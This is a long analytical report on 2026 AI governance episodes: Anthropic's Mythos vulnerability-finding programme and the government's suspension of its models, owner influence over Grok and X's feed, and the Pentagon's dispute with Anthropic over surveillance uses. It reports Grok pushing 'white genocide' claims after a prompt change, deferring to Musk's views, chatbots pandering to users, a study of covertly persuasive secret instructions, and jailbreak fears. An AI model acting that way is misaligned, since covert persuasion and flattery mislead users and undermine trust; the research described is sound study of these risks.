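In about six weeks, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Mythos also helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

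The progress report does not give the number of these flaws that partners fixed. It gives more detail on a separate search, in which Anthropic used Mythos to scan over 1,000 open-source projects.

| Stage of the open-source search, by 22 May | Flaws of high or critical severity |
|---|---|
| Mythos's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
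| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

The 530 reports include some flaws that nobody had checked first, because some maintainers asked to see them immediately.

About 62% of the flaws that people checked were as serious as Mythos had estimated. If the same share holds for the rest, the search found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Maintainers had fixed 75 in total by 22 May, but they would have to fix 75 to 150 a week to repair them all in the 6 to 12 months before rivals caught up.

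Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most of the reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it. And many maintainers, who are often volunteers, already had more work than they could handle. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

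The security expert Bruce Schneier was less forgiving in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He found "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. Publishing the details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, which is a good reason to keep them secret, but that reason does not apply to a count of the flaws the partners had fixed.

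Companies can repair their own code much faster. In three weeks, business customers patched over 2,100 flaws through Claude Security, using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos. These flaws may have been less serious than the ones in the table, so the two counts are not directly comparable. But much of the difference is probably because companies can change their own code at once, without waiting for a volunteer to read a report.

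### How far ahead Mythos was

Outsiders could not test the model, which made some of them suspicious. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who thought it "smells overhyped". The research group Epoch AI later gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which distinguishes the skill of finding a flaw from that of developing an exploit, a working way to take advantage of a known flaw.

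Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Some people had judged the two models equal based on results from an early version of Mythos, or on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

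The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The results for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggest this too. Its maintainers had reportedly already scanned the code with several other AI tools, and Mythos found only one minor flaw, along with four false alarms.

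Schneier goes further and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Even if he is right, Mythos can save defenders time. Epoch AI concluded that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered. A security executive at Cisco made a similar point in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). The same article cites an unnamed person as saying that Mythos needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, which would help unskilled attackers as well as busy defenders.

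The British government's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos and reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks that required many steps in sequence, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

These results strengthen the case for withholding Mythos, because the skill that had clearly improved was the one attackers need most. But they weaken the argument that defenders needed Mythos in particular, since a company outside Glasswing could already find many of its own flaws with a public model.

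### What early access was worth

Glasswing partners received Mythos for defensive work, but many of them also compete with companies that did not get it. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, for example, sell security to other businesses. Palo Alto Networks told customers and the public that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) in under three weeks. A competitor without such a model would have needed far more staff to do as much testing in that time. Partners also learned how to organise work around the model months before others could try it.

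The $100 million in free use would have been worth about $2 million to each of the first 50 or so partners if Anthropic had divided it equally. Without credits, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, costs $8 and $40, about a third as much, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Organisations that waited therefore paid much less for a better model, which limits how long an early lead can last.

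Nobody appears to have measured whether partners won business from the companies left out. Outsiders got much of the benefit, since a repair to Firefox protects everyone who installs it. In terms of the worked example, Glasswing was a productive tool for group A, and group B shared its output, although A may still have gained more.

In April the selected organisations had a better model than the public for almost any kind of work, but by December their advantage was mainly permission to use the same model for more kinds of security and biology research. Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which is open to the public, are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology, while vetted organisations can apply to use Mythos, which has fewer limits. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%.

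### The government's part in choosing users

On 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on secret tests of their hacking ability. Developers can voluntarily give the government such a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and work with officials to choose those partners.

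The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including these models where appropriate. Glasswing's criterion tended to miss organisations like these. The section on model releases does not authorise mandatory licensing.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers don't take part, and that a government store of sensitive information about models and threats could attract attackers. Heath's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

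The government soon used a much stronger power, export-control law. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Three days later, on a Friday evening, the government issued a directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

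Officials feared that users could "jailbreak" Fable, meaning get around its safeguards. Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had seen a demonstration that identified a few minor flaws, all already known, and had found that other public models could identify them without a jailbreak. It also said the government had given it no specific details in writing. Anthropic agreed that the state should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set out a fair and transparent process for doing so.

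| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | Anthropic |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers | The government barred foreigners, and Anthropic then cut off everyone |
| Late June | Mythos 5 | Over 100 American companies and agencies | The government gave permission |
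| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | A small group of partners | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | The public | Anthropic, after the government lifted its controls |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | The public | OpenAI |

The late June entry comes from Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The planned date for GPT-5.6's public release comes from Holmberg (2026), *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*.

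OpenAI agreed to the request and told the government which partners were taking part, according to its *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*. But it argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders. OpenAI said it agreed because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

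The US attached conditions when it lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the company agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

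The companies still build the models, design the safeguards and suggest partners, while the government can block a release or suspend a model already released. Cooperation is formally voluntary, but a company that has lost its two best models for almost three weeks has a strong reason to cooperate. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and Bove notes that the risk of another shutdown could hinder those plans. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls the result de facto licensing. In mid-October the government had still not published its framework, and it was unclear which models the framework covered.

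Lazar's distinction between authority and procedure applies here. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide who may use a dangerous tool. But the procedure was poor, because the tests were secret, the framework was unpublished and the directive gave few reasons. Earlier in the year, the government had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to allow certain military uses, which makes it harder to tell a security judgement from political pressure. An expert quoted in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) saw the episode as evidence that companies and users need more stable rules.

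Foreign customers had the least say. The directive shut them out because of their nationality, regardless of how they used the models. According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI.

### Restricted or open release

The argument for restricting access starts with the risk of misuse. In May Anthropic judged that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos safely. If such a model were released without them, almost anyone could soon attack flawed software cheaply. A developer that offers a model as a service can at least watch for abuse and cut off an abuser. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses this control once it publishes the weights.

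Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction author who was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, thinks concentrated power is the greater danger. In *Two AI futures to choose from*, he contrasts a "Singleton" world, where one extremely powerful AI keeps everyone safe, with a "Plural" world, where almost everyone has access to many powerful models. He argues that some of the worst catastrophes of the last century happened because one person, group or government had too much power, whereas the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. He therefore puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions.

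Naam's practical argument applies more directly to Mythos. He says hospitals, banks and utilities everywhere need to defend their own systems, so the tools have to reach all of them. *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026) adds that models from different developers could check one another. Naam considers several competing companies much safer than one, even if none publishes its weights, and sees open weights as a further improvement.

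Glasswing did not amount to a Singleton, because Anthropic had competitors, expected them to catch up and planned a general release. Naam's history of tyranny is a good argument against a permanent monopoly but a weaker one against a delay of a few months. It applies better to the events of June, when a single government directive cut off a model that Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A monopoly on hacking tools could also help someone carry out a coup, so even a short period of exclusive access needs outside supervision.

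The weak point in Naam's position is the assumption that wide access helps defenders at least as much as attackers. A reader of his essay asked whether a "wonderful diversity" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons would also be good. Naam would change his mind if he believed that a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. That threshold is very high, because a model could do enormous damage to hospitals and power grids while falling far short of it.

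Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, shares Naam's fear but not his remedy. He expects artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to end liberal democracy by default, because people would keep their freedoms only if whoever controlled it allowed them to. Giving everyone a powerful AI might keep power balanced, he writes, but it would also increase the risk of catastrophe from competition. He would rather pause the development of the most advanced AI. Critics in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) say a slowdown could entrench the leading companies just as others are trying to catch up.

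### How quickly others caught up

Comparable models arrived within months. Axios reported that by mid-May, five weeks after the Mythos announcement, outside testing suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits. A later comparison by Epoch AI put Mythos well ahead of the standard GPT-5.5 at exploits. Fable 5, which has similar underlying abilities but with safeguards, became available to the public nine weeks after the Mythos announcement.

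By the end of the year, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld in April, no longer looked exceptional. It scored 29.2% on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out long hacking tasks from start to finish. Anthropic later reported 67.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because each developer's scores come from different tasks.

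These dates support Anthropic's forecast that its lead would be short. They also mean that most of the repair work had to happen in the first six months, when maintainers were already struggling. However, hacking ability spread faster than unrestricted access to it, because developers put safeguards on the strongest models or offered their cyber versions only to approved users. Anyone who wanted to use a model to attack a company had to get around these restrictions or use a weaker open model.

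Weaker open models can still help both attackers and defenders. According to Epoch AI, the startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos. But recognising a flaw is only part of an attack, and Mythos's clear lead was in developing exploits.

Sceptics of the Mythos warnings noted that the launch of GPT-5.5 did not lead to a cyber catastrophe. Supporters of open release can also point to this, but it is only weak evidence that a public release of Mythos would have been harmless, since GPT-5.5 was worse at exploits. Epoch AI expected that if abilities like Mythos's became widely available, people would have to patch flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Naam's side can reply that defenders need the same models to keep up, and many Glasswing partners did use Mythos to write patches. But access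 alone would not have cleared the backlog in open-source projects, because maintainers still had to check each report and repair.

A direct test of Glasswing would compare successful attacks on software that its partners had repaired with those on similar software that nobody had scanned. Researchers could start with the further details about the flaws that Anthropic has promised to publish once users have widely installed the patches. To test Naam's claim, researchers could compare small organisations that received strong defensive tools early with similar ones that had to wait. When the US government gives rural hospitals and community banks access, it could make this comparison possible by choosing at random which go first.

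## Grok and X, AI that many use and one owner controls

Elon Musk controls both X, the social network formerly called Twitter, and Grok, a chatbot that answers questions there and in its own app. Almost anyone can use them, but Musk's companies decide how Grok answers and which posts X shows first. In 2025 Grok repeatedly produced extreme political claims, and for a time it looked up Musk's opinions before answering. Recent experiments seem at first to give conflicting results on how much this kind of control can change what people think.

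### How an owner can influence users

| Method | How it works | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The company chooses what the model learns from and which answers it rewards | Only the resulting answers, unless the company opens its records |
| Written instructions | The company adds a text, called a system prompt, to every conversation | The text, if the company publishes all of it |
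| Sources | The company influences what the model searches and which results it prefers | Any searches and links the chatbot displays |
| Feed ranking | Software decides which posts each user sees first | The difference from an unranked feed, if users share what they see |

Training is the hardest of these to inspect. Outsiders can often tell that a chatbot's answers lean one way, but the answers don't show which method caused this or whether anyone intended it. Researchers can sometimes test one method at a time. For example, *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) measures how far the arguments in a model's source documents change its position on controversial issues.

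### Grok's failures in 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including some about baseball. xAI, the Musk company that develops Grok, blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to IT-Online. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the change bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and have staff watch for problems around the clock. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

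The instruction was so specific that someone evidently wanted Grok to give that answer, but no public evidence shows that Musk ordered it. People noticed the change because Grok made the claims even when users asked about other subjects. If it had made them only when users asked about South Africa, the change might have lasted much longer.

The next incident looks more like an error. On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Four days later Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, members of Congress wrote that Grok repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI apologised and said that outdated code had made Grok echo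 extremist posts by X users. The instructions xAI blamed also described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", so xAI apparently wanted a blunter chatbot, though it probably didn't intend Grok to praise Hitler.

xAI released Grok 4 the same week, and users found that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering. In one answer about Israel and Palestine, 54 of the 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). In *Grok* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison describes getting a similar result on his first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported, and Grok searched Musk's posts about the conflict, according to its log. The Decoder reported such searches for questions about abortion and free speech, but not for one about the best type of mango.

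xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to match the company's position. xAI changed the prompts to stop this. If the explanation is right, nobody had to tell Grok to defer to Musk. The effect on users was the same either way, because one man's posts shaped the answers that everyone else received.

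Musk has also tried to steer Grok openly. According to Maginative, he wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours on the system prompt, trying to avoid both "woke" answers and "mechahitler", but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model. He expected a new model to do better. His post is direct evidence that Grok's owner wanted to change its politics and found it difficult.

Other evidence suggests the same difficulty. PsyPost describes a study in which Grok's judgements on social and political issues resembled those of its main competitors, despite its "anti-woke" branding. According to Hvylya, Grok's fact-checks on X also roughly matched professionals' fact-checks, and it labelled Republicans' posts as misinformation more often than Democrats'.

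### Voting advice in 2026

In November 2025, the conservative website PJ Media (2025) complained that Grok recommended Democrats when users showed it sample ballots. A larger test in October 2026 found the opposite. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and state governor. Each model had to name one candidate and was asked three times per race. The researchers gave both models web search and used the interfaces that developers use to build the models into their own products.

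The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *AI也有政黨傾向？* that when Grok chose a candidate from one of the two main parties, it picked the Republican in 952 of 1,038 answers, or 92%. GPT picked the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 such answers, or 97%. Each model also refused to choose in more than a fifth of its 1,437 answers.

The models relied on different sources. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) reports that GPT relied on Wikipedia and news outlets that have content deals with OpenAI. When the researchers switched off search and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441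 of the 479 races, compared with 43 for GPT. Grok's choices therefore seem to depend heavily on what it finds online, although the researchers changed the question as well as the search setting.

None of this proves that Musk told Grok to favour Republicans, because a political lean can also come from the text a model was trained on or the websites that rank highly in a search. GPT leaned even more strongly towards Democrats, and few people would take that as proof that OpenAI had ordered it.

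OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that the consumer versions of both chatbots refused the question, though Parikh later got similar recommendations from them by making simple changes to the prompt. Grok's developer, now called SpaceXAI, did not respond in time to comment. It also faces lawsuits, covered by Masnick and Bode, over sexualised images that people made with Grok, but these concern a different kind of harm.

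### The experiment on X's feed

The clearest evidence that one of Musk's systems has changed political opinions comes from X's feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes an experiment with 4,965 active American users in the summer of 2023. At the time, X's chronological feed showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. Its algorithmic feed, the default, reordered these posts and added others from accounts the user did not follow. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks.

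About three-quarters of the participants had already been using the algorithmic feed, so the researchers could measure what happened when some people switched it on and others off.

| Outcome | Level with the algorithm left off | Change when switched on (percentage points) | Change when switched off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | 37.8% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
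| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Only the changes from switching the algorithm on are statistically significant. When people switched it on, their combined answers to the questions on policy and current news moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Their party loyalties and hostility towards the other party did not change. The effect seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to compare political groups reliably.

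Gauthier and colleagues think switching the algorithm off had no effect mainly because the algorithm changes whom people follow. Participants who switched it on began following conservative activists. By the end, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had left it off. Someone who has used the algorithm for years may already follow such accounts and keep seeing their posts after switching it off. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have been easier to influence for some other reason. A small sample does not explain the lack of effect, because the part of the experiment that tested switching the algorithm off had about three times as many people as the part that tested switching it on.

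The algorithm showed conservative posts about 20% more often than the chronological feed did, and posts from news organisations 58% less often. This does not establish intent either, because the political lean may be a by-product of promoting popular posts. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Musk bought the company. X can change the algorithm at any time, so the results may not apply to the feed people see today.

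### Chatbots in an open argument

A chatbot can change people's minds much more in a single conversation if it argues openly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues, prepared for hours and could win cash bonuses.

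The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. AI also beat professional fundraisers when both asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised an extra 21p per person and the fundraisers an extra 7p.

Much of AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The most persuasive conversations contained the most checkable claims, whether or not the claims were true. People were poor at telling when the other side was making things up.

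Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this could give power to a chatbot's owner even if everyone has equal access. If two rival campaigns use the same chatbot, its owner can decide which positions it argues for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents, but they would still depend on the owner's rules.

### Why covert persuasion had little effect

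An owner who wants to influence users secretly needs a subtler method than having the chatbot start an argument with everyone. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested one in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

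The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The 95% confidence interval for the covert arguments' effect on the vote is −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero.

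The open conversation was about ten times as effective, and the results suggest two main reasons. The first is that many people never received the covert message. Basic income came up in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. Among people who received an argument because of the secret instructions, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, twice the average for the whole group.

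That still leaves a fivefold difference, probably because passing mentions are not very persuasive. In a conversation that mentioned basic income, the covert chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, while the open chatbot wrote 212. Repetition did not seem to help. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, but their opinions did not change more.

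The timing of the surveys may also exaggerate the difference. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while the effects of many of the covert arguments had days or weeks to fade before they were measured. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the 21-point shift faded at the same rate, about 3 points would remain.

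The two studies are consistent because AI is very persuasive when someone argues with it for ten minutes or more, but people seldom do this unless a researcher pays them. A feed's owner can show users political posts without waiting for them to raise the subject, and about half the posts in X's algorithmic feed were political. This may help explain why seven weeks of the feed moved opinions more than three times as far as eight weeks of covert argument, although the two experiments asked about different issues.

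### Small effects across millions of users

Suppose five million people vote in a referendum, one million of them use the same chatbot, and it moves 1% of its users from "no" to "yes". Each of those 10,000 people takes a vote from "no" and adds one to "yes", so the margin changes by 20,000 votes, or 0.4% of the total. This would reverse only a very close result. At the top of the confidence interval, a shift of 3.7%, the margin would change by about 1.5% of the total.

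Open persuasion would have the same effect on the vote if about one user in 21 had such a conversation shortly before voting. But political conversations with chatbots are rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for a week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in 0.01%. In a Pew Research Center survey that Сизов cites, 8% of Americans said they used chatbots for information about elections.

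Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have firm views on it. They expect covert persuasion to work less well on divisive issues or in major elections. But they did not try training a model to be more persuasive, which a determined company could do.

A small effect is more worrying when it comes from an owner, because it pushes everyone in the direction the owner chooses instead of partly cancelling out, as millions of unrelated mistakes by a chatbot would. Political opponents also can't answer a covert argument the way they can answer an advertisement, because they don't know about it.

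### Competition and the freedom to leave

If half of all voters used a chatbot that favoured Republicans and the other half used one that favoured Democrats, the effects on an election might roughly cancel out, but each voter would still get one-sided advice. People may also choose a chatbot that already agrees with them. Brookings reports that new models on conservative social media sites are dividing the market along political lines.

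Chatbots also tend to agree with whoever is using them. *AI Pandering* describes tests in which ChatGPT and Grok adjusted their political answers to the views they inferred from a conversation, moving towards the user's original position in 60% to 90% of conversations. This could deepen existing divisions, but it also makes it harder to win users over to the owner's views, because a chatbot that argues with its users may be less popular.

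Velez and colleagues found some evidence of this commercial risk. People in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not use it measurably less during the experiment, but the researchers paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week.

Switching chatbots is fairly easy for someone who notices a problem. Leaving X is harder, because users lose their followers and may lose touch with the people they follow. A journalist or politician who depends on an audience there may stay despite disliking how the owner ranks posts.

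### Published instructions and outside audits

xAI now has a public collection of Grok's prompts, but it has not always been complete. After the antisemitic posts of July 2025, Willison noticed that the line about offending the politically correct did not appear anywhere in the published history. He suggested that xAI update the collection automatically whenever it changed a prompt. In Convovo's test more than a year later, each request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens, perhaps 900 words, that the researchers had not written and could not read. This text may be harmless, such as directions for using a search tool, but outsiders cannot check. Even a complete set of prompts would not reveal what the company did in training.

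Outside audits depend less on the company's honesty. Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so auditors could ask the same questions regularly and look for changes. Some organisations already run similar tests. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested chatbots from six developers with voters' questions and disputed claims about elections, and compared their English and Spanish answers.

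These audits should be good at finding a broad lean like the one in Convovo's results, but they could miss instructions that apply only to certain users or only for a few days before an election. Auditors also need to test the version people actually use, since the consumer apps refused a question that the developer versions answered. A secret loyalty would be even harder to find, because a developer could train a model to hide it.

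A feed is harder to audit than a chatbot because every user sees a different one. Gauthier and colleagues therefore paid participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each version of their feed, and 784 did so at the start. The researchers could do this without X's cooperation, but they needed the chronological feed for comparison, so X could make such studies much harder by removing it.

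## The US military's dispute with Anthropic over the use of Claude

An AI company can also try to limit what a government does by attaching conditions to the models it sells. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When they could not agree, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from government work. Two courts have since disagreed about whether this was legal.

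### The contract and the ultimatum

The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited the two disputed uses.

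These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not alter a model or switch it off once the Pentagon had it. It also could not see the military's prompts, so it might never have known if someone had broken the terms.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

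| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Hegseth orders officials to put "any lawful use" terms in every Pentagon contract for AI |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic publicly refuses |
| 27 February | Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth bars military contractors from doing any business with the company |
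| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and Washington |
| 26 March | Lin, in San Francisco, suspends the measures before her |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend a parallel designation under another law |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
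| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then threatened either to label the company a security risk or to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

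The talks continued after the government punished Anthropic. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote a memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat. Two days later he sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

### How many analysts it would take to watch everyone

Mass surveillance has always required a lot of staff. American agencies can buy location histories and other personal data from brokers, often without a warrant, but someone has to make sense of them. A rough estimate shows how much of this work a language model could do. It assumes that:

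- The United States has 270 million adults, who each produce 1,000 words of records a day, including messages, posts, purchases and places visited.
- An analyst reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, works 220 days a year and costs $100,000 a year.
- A thousand words make about 1,333 tokens, and the model writes a 20-token verdict on each person every day.
- The models cost the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 did in the bargaining experiments described earlier.

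Each analyst could read 120,000 words a day, enough to cover 120 people. Watching every adult would take 2.25 million analysts on any given day. Allowing for days off, the total staff would be 3.7 million, nearly three times the number of people on active duty in the US armed forces.

| Who reads the records | Analysts employed | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts only | 3.7 million | $373 billion |
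| Cheaper model only | 0 | $44 million |
| More expensive model only | 0 | $279 million |
| Cheaper model, with analysts checking everyone it flags | 3,900 | $431 million |

The last row assumes that the government is looking for 10,000 people, and that the model flags 99% of them and, by mistake, one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag about 280,000 people a day, 27 out of every 28 of them wrongly. Analysts could catch many of these mistakes, but only by reading innocent people's records.

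The estimate leaves out the cost of obtaining and storing the records. It also makes the change look newer than it is, because agencies already use software to search for keywords and suspicious patterns instead of reading everything. But a keyword search can't reliably distinguish a threat from a joke, or identify strike organisers from ordinary messages. The first two rows differ by a factor of more than 8,000, so even large errors in the assumptions would not close the gap.

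Cheap surveillance would give a government more power over its citizens, who would gain no new power in return. Officials could find critics, journalists' sources or protest organisers early enough to pressure them. People who expected this might keep quiet, as facial recognition seems to have reduced some protest in China. A programme that employs 3,900 people instead of millions also has far fewer people who might refuse to take part or tell the press.

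Anthropic's restriction on surveillance protected only Americans. Its terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, so people in other countries could not rely on the company to limit how the US government watched them.

### Weapons that choose their targets

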